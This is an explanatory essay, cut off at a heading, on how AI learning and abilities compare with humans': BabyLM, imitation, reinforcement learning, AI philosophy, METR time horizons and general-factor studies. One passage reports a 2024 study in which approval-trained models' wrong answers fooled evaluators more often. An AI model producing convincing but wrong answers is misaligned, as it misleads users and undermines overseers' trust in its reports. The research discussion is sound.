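A child who hears ten million words a year would need more than a million years to hear as much as DeepSeek V3 trained on. The multiples are rough because the training text includes computer code and many languages, and because tokenizers differ. Motif 3's tokenizer fits more text into each token than most do. Its developers estimate that the model's training text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers they compared, which would put its multiple above 110,000.

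A ratio of 100,000 overstates the difference in one way. A child learns a language and some everyday facts from 100 million words, whereas a model also learns law, chemistry and programming from its trillions of words. A developer who wanted a model only to write grammatically would need far less text.

Children also take in much more than words. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have received at least as much raw data as there is in the text used to train a large language model. This extra data might explain why children need so few words to learn a language. But blind children learn to speak roughly as well as sighted ones, so sight can't be essential to learning a language quickly.

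### Models on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, measures how much of the gap better methods can close. Entrants train a language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "these cats sleep" and "these cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

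*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best score on this test is 81% for a model trained on 10 million words and 86% for one trained on 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90%, and people's pooled answers score 96%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on little data did about as well on the test as a version of Llama with 70 billion weights.

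A model can learn most common grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but under more generous conditions. The competition's rules have let models go through their text about ten times since 2025, and earlier entrants had no such limit. A third of the best model's text also came from educational web pages, and another third was textbook-style writing generated by a larger model. Through that writing, the best model may have picked up some of what the larger model had learned from its own, far bigger training set.

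The small models do much worse on some rarer kinds of grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", which belongs to the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Children rarely get this wrong, even though few of the sentences they hear show which rule is right. GPT-type models scored barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help. Children have usually heard about 50 million words by age five, when their grammar is much like an adult's.

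Chomsky attributes the children's success to inborn constraints on what a grammar can be. If he is right, evolution gave children part of what a model has to learn from data. Bazin and colleagues say that the small models have not refuted Chomsky, though some linguists and philosophers claim they have, and that the models' failures don't prove him right either.

Other abilities hardly appear at this scale. Charpentier and colleagues found that the small models could not reliably learn a new task from examples in the prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The small models also scored below people on tests of understanding, and well below children at grasping what a speaker implies. Much of what makes a language model useful on unfamiliar tasks seems to need more text than any child hears.

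Entrants who copied the circumstances of childhood gained little. Arranging the text by hand from simple to complex brought no consistent benefit. Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Changes to the network or to the prediction task helped more, though in 2025 nobody in the 100-million-word division beat the previous year's winner. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that no entry that used pictures beat the organisers' own models. Only one team entered such a model in 2025, so this is weak evidence about the value of sight. The paper also reports that no entry that learned from a teacher model beat the text-only entries. Results from the 2026 round are due at a workshop in late October.

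Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models learn differently, because speech addressed to children should help a system that learns as children do. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive because, as they mention, children in some societies learn to talk even though they hear very little speech addressed to them. There is better evidence for the gap in efficiency than for any explanation of it.

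### What human text passes on

A model that needs 100,000 times more text than a child can still resemble people, because people wrote the text. The model learns grammar and facts from it, but also which distinctions people draw and what they consider worth stating. Bentham's Bulldog expects models to absorb many human intuitions this way, and notes that current models' answers match the intuition that pointless intense pain is bad.

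Language models can also absorb human errors. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked language models questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The larger models were generally less truthful than the smaller ones, because they were better at predicting what people write, and people often repeat these misconceptions. Developers have since corrected many such answers with further training, so the pattern applies more to text prediction than to the chatbots that companies now sell.

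Text records some human abilities much better than others. People write a lot about history but very little about how to balance on a bicycle, which they can do but can't easily put into words. A presumption that AI and humans have similar abilities, if it is based on training data, should therefore be stronger for writing essays than for riding a bicycle.

### Can an imitator surpass its sources?

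Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that a model that learns by imitating people can become better than them, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list numbers followed by their prime factors. The writer can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a model reading from left to right reaches 8,633 first and has to find the factors, which is much harder. Similarly, a scientist can write down the result of an experiment because she ran it, but a model has to predict the result from her description of the method.

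Predicting text perfectly would therefore require abilities that its writers lacked. But training rewards a model only for improvements that the algorithm can find, and such pages are a tiny part of the text. Yudkowsky did not expect a model to factor large numbers. His argument shows that the training task can reward abilities above the human level, but it doesn't estimate how far above that level a model will get.

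In some experiments, models have surpassed the people who produced their training data. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, which is beginner level. The model reached a rating of about 1500 when it always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. A player rated 500 above an opponent normally takes about 95% of the points in their games.

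The gain comes from what is in effect a vote among the players in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of weak players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% divide evenly among six mistakes. A model that predicts these players accurately gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. If it always chooses the most probable move, it plays the best move every time, although most of the players miss it. But if 60% of the players made the *same* mistake, the model would make it every time. Zhang and colleagues found no such gain when they trained on players rated up to 1500, and suggested that those players' games were not varied enough.

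A model can also combine what different writers knew. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while others described blood abnormalities in Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and apparently no author had connected their findings. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. A model that trains on nearly everything in print has many more opportunities to make such connections than Swanson had.

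In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, many of which were wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 ended up performing well above the weaker model, at roughly the level of GPT-3.5. It had already learned a great deal from text, so the weak answers mainly indicated which task the researchers wanted. Bad examples therefore need not limit a model to their quality if it already has the ability, but the result is less relevant to abilities that a model would have to learn from the examples themselves.

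### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning does not require human examples. If a grader can recognise success, the algorithm can reinforce a method that no person has used.

The clearest case is the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, described in 2017, learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a similar network to imitate strong human players. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played much worse.

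Language models have similarly improved by training on problems whose answers can be checked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek V3 without first giving the model examples of worked solutions. The model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities to a model or makes existing ones reliable. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the originals solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts, so they could already produce the solutions. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia responded the same year with a small model that they had trained for much longer on more varied tasks. It solved some problems that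 the original never solved, however many attempts it had. Both studies used models that are modest by today's standards, and the answer probably depends on how long the training lasts. The distinction hardly matters to a user who gets one attempt, because a model that used to succeed once in a hundred attempts and now succeeds nearly always has, for that user, gained an ability.

Go and competition mathematics both have perfect graders. When people grade an AI's work during training, its ability is limited by how well they can judge the results rather than how well they can do the task. This limit is often higher, since many readers who could never write a great novel can recognise one.

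### From bad hands to bad philosophy

Wei Dai's doubts about AI and philosophy concern fields where both the training examples and the graders are poor. He made the argument in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* in early 2024, when image generators could produce impressive landscapes but often drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs.

Dai collected the explanations he had seen. A hand can take many poses and hold many objects, and a single picture shows only part of it. In most photographs, hands are small and blurred. They also make up so little of the training data that a network gains little by getting them right, and developers hadn't collected enough good pictures to make up for this.

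He thought all of these problems were temporary. How a hand works is well understood, and anyone can see when a picture shows one incorrectly. Developers who need more good pictures can simply take them.

Dai argued that philosophy poses the same problems for AI as drawing hands, but without the same solutions. Good philosophical writing is scarce, much of the rest is unhelpful, and philosophy as a whole is a small part of the training text. Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, state the principles that make it good, or easily tell whether an answer is an improvement. Dai therefore feared that AI might still reason badly about philosophy long after it had mastered drawing hands and other subjects.

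Some readers doubted the comparison. One suspected that the landscapes were just as wrong as the hands, but that people notice mistakes in hands more. Dai replied that no human artist who could paint such landscapes would get the number of fingers wrong, so the generators' skills were uneven by human standards. Another reader pointed out that generators had mastered faces years earlier. Faces usually have the same layout, and the internet is full of selfies, whereas hand positions vary in almost every way. This fits Dai's account that ability depends on the data.

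Dai later added that AI had become much better at generating hands. But when he showed four leading models a picture with eight fingers in it, three counted ten and one counted twelve. Those models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current models.

Dai had said that hands would be fixable, so their improvement does not refute him. It would count against him if AI got better at philosophy just as quickly without better data or better feedback.

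### Would the skill transfer, and would anyone notice?

One reader asked Dai why AI would not become good at philosophy by default, since models can learn from the existing philosophical literature and people can grade their arguments. The reader thought that if a model were still bad at philosophy, people would easily notice and would not give it power, just as nobody would employ AI as a mathematician if it were bad at mathematics.

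Research on transfer gives some support to the idea that training on subjects with checkable answers could improve a model's ethical reasoning. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models that had improved at mathematics and found that most had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained one model further on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning also improved its other abilities, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged them. This suggests that skill can spread from a checkable subject to others if the training method is right. But most of the other tests, which covered areas such as science and planning, also had right answers, so the spread to ethics remains a guess.

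The claim that people would notice is harder to defend. Philosophers often can't agree on which arguments are mistaken, whereas competent mathematicians can agree that a proof contains an error. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, philosophers split almost evenly among the three main families of moral theory. If graders rewarded a model for good ethics, it might learn the graders' opinions or just how to sound convincing.

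The second danger exists even where questions have right answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that after a model was trained on human approval, its wrong answers to reading and programming questions fooled evaluators more often, though it had become no better at the tasks. Dai's reader accepted that evaluation might be hard, but thought this difficulty was part of a general problem of rewarding answers that only look good, and saw no reason to single out philosophy. Dai answered that mistakes in other fields, such as economic policy, are easier to recover from.

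Noticing a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. By one reader's account, people had been noticing badly drawn hands in AI-generated images since about 2018, and one group released a set of hand pictures for training in 2020. The problem was still notorious in 2024. If developers took that long to fix a fault every customer could see, they might take longer to fix one that only some philosophers point out.

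Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, takes a position between Dai's and the reader's. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he distinguishes the ability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it. He expects AIs to gain the ability eventually by default, since an AI that is better than humans at everything is by definition better at philosophy. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the ability will arrive early or last. Carlsmith concedes that the timing may matter and that developers might need specialised data to get the ability sooner, but he worries more about disposition.

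Carlsmith largely agrees with Dai about feedback. A forecaster can practise on questions that will resolve next month, and an engineer can test a safety argument on a system that can do little harm, but answers to ethical questions can never be checked against results in this way. He also suspects that some questions, such as what counts as manipulation in a situation nobody has met before, have no objectively correct answer, only answers that people would endorse. If so, skill at physics might help an AI very little with them. Its training on human writing might help more, because that writing records how people have extended their concepts to new cases.

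Both Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote as a guest of the research organisation Forethought, hope to go beyond human examples by relying on human judgement. In Bentham's Bulldog's version, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. Each generation must be able to recognise philosophy that is better than its own. That isn't always possible, since checking that a chess move is the best can take as much work as finding it. The procedure might also produce brilliant followers of Kant and equally brilliant utilitarians who never agree.

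Bentham's Bulldog prefers a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to reason by different rules, find out which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those rules on questions whose answers can't be checked. This assumes that methods that work in science also work in philosophy, which Dai doubts. Bentham's Bulldog admits that they may not, and sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

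### Does ability follow cheap checking?

Dai's argument implies a prediction that people can test without settling what good philosophy is. If feedback matters as much as he thinks, AI's abilities should run ahead on tasks where a computer can check success quickly and many times over, and lag on other tasks. A computer has to do the checking because a training run needs millions of checks, even if a person could do each one at a glance, such as spotting a sixth finger in an image.

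The rapid progress in mathematics and programming fits this prediction. Patel's trouble getting models to choose good clips, a job with no automatic check, fits it too.

Translation and conversation fit the prediction less well. Language models became good at both mainly by predicting text, before developers made much use of automatically graded tasks, and no computer can definitively judge whether a translation is good. An enormous supply of human examples made this possible. The prediction should therefore be that abilities lag where checking is difficult and good examples are also scarce. Dai says that philosophy meets both conditions, though someone who thinks well of the existing philosophical literature could dispute that good examples are scarce.

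The ARC-AGI-3 games pose the opposite problem. A computer scores them automatically, yet the best models scored almost nothing in March 2026. By September, Astra scored far higher, even in the Standard harness. Ease of checking was therefore a poor guide to how able the models were in March, but it may be a better guide to how fast they would improve. The rise is only weak evidence for the theory, because better general reasoning and memory could have produced it without any training on similar games.

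Ethics seems to be a counterexample. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". If those ratings measured ethical skill, AI had reached an expert standard in a subject where answers can't be checked easily. But an adviser who was persuasive and wrong could earn the same ratings, so Dai could accept the result without changing his mind.

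Commercial demand complicates all these comparisons. Programming has automatic checks, plentiful examples and customers who pay well, and any of the three could explain why AI is so good at it. Tasks with only one of these advantages are the most informative. If automatic checking is the reason, AI should improve quickly at obscure puzzles that a computer can grade but nobody would pay to have solved, and slowly at planning a trial, which clients pay a lot for but no computer can grade.

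## How closely AI strengths and weaknesses match human ones

Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to compare AI's abilities with people's, for example by saying that AI is better at programming and worse at planning a trial. People and language models differ so much in their bodies, histories and goals that "more able than a human" may have no clear meaning.

### Does the comparison make sense?

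Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, place researchers' views on a spectrum. *Realists* hold that intelligence is a single capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that one can rank all systems by it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this view a formula in 2007:

intelligence of a system = the sum, over all environments, of (weight of the environment × how well the system achieves its goals there).

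*Pluralists* hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each inseparable from a particular body and environment. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. This works well on featureless sand but would work badly in a forest, where an animal has to go around obstacles and can steer by landmarks. A realist would say that ants and forest animals solve the same problem of planning a path under different conditions. A pluralist would reply that "planning a path" is a human description of what the ant does. Strict pluralists therefore regard any ranking of ants, people and language models as a category error.

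Many researchers are somewhere in between. Some believe in a single underlying process but test each ability separately, because nobody has a practical universal test. Others will say that one system is better than another at a task, but not that it is more intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out a problem with strict pluralism. If every strategy that keeps an animal alive counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and people who refuse all comparisons will struggle to tell whether a machine is becoming dangerous.

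Strict pluralism also undermines a strong presumption of difference, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. That presumption still relies on comparing AI with people. For example, someone who expects AI to be better than people at physics and worse at ethics is making two such comparisons.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, offers seven mock proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because size can mean height, weight or volume. Nobody can say for certain whether a tall, thin person is larger than a short, heavy one, but a container ship is larger than both by all three measures.

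The joke works because the ship is larger on every measure, so the weight given to each measure doesn't matter. AI may not be such a clear case. In an invented example, a physicist scores 80 in physics and 60 in ethics, while an AI scores 95 and 40. The AI has the higher total only if physics counts for more than about 57% of it. If the AI improved to 65 in ethics, it would be ahead at any weighting. The objection about meaning is therefore a good one against overall rankings of systems with uneven abilities. It is much weaker against comparisons on a single task, which are all that most of the dispute about defaults requires.

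### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI's abilities to stay uneven by human standards. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange". Strange intelligence is far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Even within one field, it may combine brilliant insights with mistakes that few humans would make.

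Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and there is no neutral way to list and weigh them, so equally reasonable scoring methods might give the same system very different results. Using human abilities as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because humans have a peculiar profile too. We learn languages easily, but we reason poorly about abstract propositions and cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or detect electric fields in water. Since AI has a different architecture, different goals and no evolutionary past, Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason why its strengths should match ours.

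Image classifiers are their main example. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet a network that recognised the object in the original confidently names something else. Critics often take this as proof that the network never learned what the object looks like. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation. They altered photographs so that a network would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, then trained a new network on them using the first network's wrong answers as labels. Almost every label looked wrong to a human, but the new network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The networks must therefore have been using patterns that people can't see but that do help to tell cats from dogs.

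Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody regards as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that a bizarre mistake on one task doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, and a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it is broadly able. They also agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that AI may never go through a stage of being like a normal human. Someone waiting for that stage as a warning that superhuman AI is near might wait too long.

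Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale is convincing, but it doesn't show how uneven AI's abilities are. They acknowledge that a single score loses a lot of information only if a system's abilities are weakly related. Most evidence suggests that human abilities are related. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, though they still dispute the cause. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks that human abilities are largely separate. For AI, researchers should measure how strongly abilities are related rather than deduce it from how the systems work.

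### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec remarked that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. The general form is that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks made similar observations in the 1980s. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker used the idea to predict that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

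Thirty-two years later, robots have not replaced gardeners or cooks, but a language model can now easily handle a receptionist's conversation. This is a serious exception, because ordinary talk used to be easy for people and very hard for machines. Vision is a partial exception. Models can describe most photographs, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel still list the reliable interpretation of everyday scenes among AI's weaknesses. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but their developers spent well over a decade on that one skill.

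The paradox has held up best for handling objects. Astra took minutes to stand three bottles upright with robotic arms, but it does very well at problems most adults would not know how to start solving.

The evidence for Moravec's paradox as a general law, though, comes from a biased sample of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as adding two small numbers, and some are hard for both, such as forecasting the economy ten years ahead. These tasks don't seem paradoxical, so they rarely come up in discussions of the paradox. To find out whether difficulty for people predicts difficulty for AI, researchers need to test both on tasks of all kinds.

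### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR has done this for software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that take skilled people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, a small program for the computer's command line. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input to a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

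The researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on each task. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. The models' average success rate fell steadily as task length increased. The logarithm of task length accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates between tasks.

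For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve. In a simple form, it is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's *time horizon* and β sets how steeply its success falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Time horizons are in human time, so a horizon of one hour doesn't mean that the model works for an hour. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates from 228 tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

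A 50% success rate is too low for most work. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the curve gives these chances for a model with a one-hour horizon:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 88% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 10 hours | 12% |

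Extending the same curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about 17 seconds, but Kwa and colleagues warn that they had too little data to measure very high success rates.

People aren't fully reliable either. In the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, argues that researchers should compare models with this human success rate instead of a fixed 50% or 80%. It suggests, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI might then reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR has given the human success rates little emphasis because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so some may have given up on tasks they could have completed.

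### How much the match in time shows

METR's result counts against Moravec's paradox as a general law. At least in software, how long a task takes a person is enough to make a good guess at whether models can do it. If tasks that are hard for people were usually easy for machines, models would have done better on the long tasks than on the short ones.

The fact that AI fails more often at tasks that take people longer is weaker evidence that AI works or fails as people do. Long tasks usually contain more steps, and any worker who sometimes makes mistakes is more likely to make one in a longer series. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considers a simple model in which an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, and the tasks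 it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. The measured gap is wider, as one would expect if tasks that take people the same time vary in difficulty for AI, and Kwa and colleagues report that they do. Ord mentions simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as quick for people but hard for AI, and there are other tasks that would take people extremely long but AI very little time.

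The correlation is also strong partly because the longest tasks, at thirty hours, take more than 100,000 times as long as the shortest, at one second. Similarly, body weight predicts strength very well across mice, dogs and horses, but much less well among horses alone. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let METR's data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. By their estimate, a tenfold increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

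METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that models were nearing the top of what the tasks could measure, so the results depended more on the method of analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

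The match also depends on whose completion times are used to measure a task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from METR's software to the people who maintain it and to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer. The models' success rates fitted what the contractors' times would predict, but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. This makes sense if models resemble skilled newcomers, who know how to program but don't know the project. It also agrees with Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that models don't learn a job by doing it.

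Most of the tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, the conditions in which reinforcement learning works best. The researchers rated tasks for "messiness", based on features such as whether the situation changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, though they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

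Outside software, how long a task takes people may be a poorer guide to how hard it is for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT 3.5's success on school science questions was unrelated to how many people got them wrong. The questions required different knowledge and insight, but all were short. The two findings are compatible if models, like people, do worse on long tasks than short ones, but resemble people less in which short questions they get wrong.

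### One number for many abilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a different attempt to put AI's abilities on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it to combine many benchmarks, including ones that few models have taken. Its method comes from item-response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who sat different exams. Each model gets one number for ability, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted score is

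1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where s is the sharpness. Suppose a model's ability is 2 and s is 1. It should score about 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and about 27% on one of difficulty 3. A computer searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known scores. If some models took both an old benchmark and a new one, they link the two, so Epoch can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 that shares no benchmark with it.

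Nguyen and Fithian point out a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. A score on Epoch's index compares models with one another but has no unit outside the index, while METR's horizon is expressed in hours of human work.

A single number works well only if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything else, and several researchers have checked this. They look for a *general factor*, the one weighted average of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in mental tests. In models, it accounts for more:

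- David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put it at about 66% in a 2024 study of 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that they also needed a second factor, which covered reading, writing and specialist knowledge.
- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks.
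- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single factor, though that factor doesn't fully explain the correlations between some tests with similar content, such as tests of mathematics and of general knowledge that includes science.

Scores on different tests rise together partly because models have improved over time. Later models are larger and better trained than earlier ones, so they do better on everything, as older children would if tested alongside younger ones. Krakauer removed the trend over time, and the general factor still accounted for 77%. Models also learn from much the same text, and their developers try to do well on the same famous benchmarks, so the scores could be correlated even if no single ability explains them.

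Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as developers train models specifically to reason. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is very weak evidence. By then, the best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests. The difference between scores of 95% and 96% is mostly noise, which would weaken the correlations even if the models weren't specialising. With all the models pooled, the general factor still accounted for over 90% of the variation on the same four benchmarks.

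### Why a general factor doesn't make AI human-like

A strong general factor seems to support the presumption of similarity, because people have one too. But it only describes how models differ from each other. They could all share a profile that no human has. Imagine three models and a typical person with these scores:

| | Text puzzles | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% |
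| Model C | 80% | 50% |
| Typical person | 70% | 95% |

The models' scores on the two kinds of puzzle are perfectly correlated, so a single number is enough to rank them. That number would not show that the person is slightly worse than Model C at text puzzles but far better at picture puzzles.

Real models show a similar pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a grid of figures and fills in the missing one. People scored about 81% with pictures but only about 44% when the researchers replaced the figures with strings of characters, while the models did better with text.

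In another test, the player must find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. People found it hard to remember where they had looked, but scored 98% of the maximum when they could see a record of their moves. The models had the full record throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 63% on one picture version and 99% after the researchers added a text description of the same boxes. The text contained no new information, so the model probably had trouble reading the picture and keeping track of what it showed.

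In the third test, the player sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and has to notice when the rule changes. More of the models reached the human range on this test than on the other two.

Haznitrama and colleagues also examined whether the same versions of the tests were hard for models and people. For eight of the ten models, the correlation was around zero or negative, so these models tended to do no worse, and sometimes better, on the versions that were hard for people. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro it was 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as between one person and another. Only eleven people took most of the tests, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern is real, the strongest models of 2025 had become more like people in what was hard for them, which is the opposite of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view would suggest.

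The general factor suggests that a model that is good at physics compared with other AIs will also be good at other things compared with them. This isn't enough to infer that an AI that does physics as well as a good physicist also reasons about ethics as well as a person. One would also need to know how AI in general compares with people at ethics. The benchmarks in these studies mostly test mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, so they don't show that skill at ethics is part of the general factor.

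### Gaps that closed, and gaps that remain

ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, was one of the clearest examples of a task that was much easier for people than for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. At launch, people averaged 60% and OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%.

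In 2025, someone who presumed that AI falls short of humans could reasonably have said that models were unable to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Eighteen months later, that person has to accept that models can do this or explain how they solve the puzzles without it. Training might be the explanation, because developers had a strong reason to train on puzzles of this kind. But that explanation becomes harder to defend each time models come to solve a new set of puzzles that they failed at first, as they largely have with ARC-AGI-3.

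The original gap was weak evidence for the presumption of difference too. The foundation looked for puzzles that people could solve and AI could not, so it was bound to find a large gap. Kwa and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks whose designers discard the questions that current models answer correctly. Such benchmarks show that gaps exist, but not how common they are across human tasks. The duration of a gap is more informative because the designers don't choose it.

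By this standard, physical skill is the most durable weakness. Moravec described it in 1988, and Astra's slowness with the bottles shows that one of the best models of late 2026 still has it. AI also has trouble learning a job over weeks of practice, a weakness people don't share. It is less certain that the trouble with pictures has lasted, because Haznitrama and colleagues tested models from 2025, and ARC-AGI-2 shows how much AI can improve in a year and a half.

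These results count against every default, though not equally. The presumption that AI's profile will match the human one failed badly on pictures and physical skill, but did much better on the length of software tasks, and perhaps on what the strongest models find hard. The presumption that AI will keep falling short of humans failed on conversation and ARC-AGI-2. People who expected an uneven profile were right overall, but almost any set of scores would count as uneven.

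Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the riskier prediction that AI will keep making mistakes few humans would make, even as it becomes extremely capable. To test this fairly, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from what people ordinarily do, before anyone knew how AI would perform on them, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the failures became rarer and more like human ones, the presumption of similarity would be better supported. If each generation failed at new tasks that people find easy, strange intelligence would look like a lasting feature of AI rather than a stage in its development.

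## Whether the human level is a limit

When AI catches up with people at a task, it may level off there or keep improving, as chess programs did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that many important tasks are unlike chess, and that even very advanced AI will do little better than skilled people at them.

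### Two predictions

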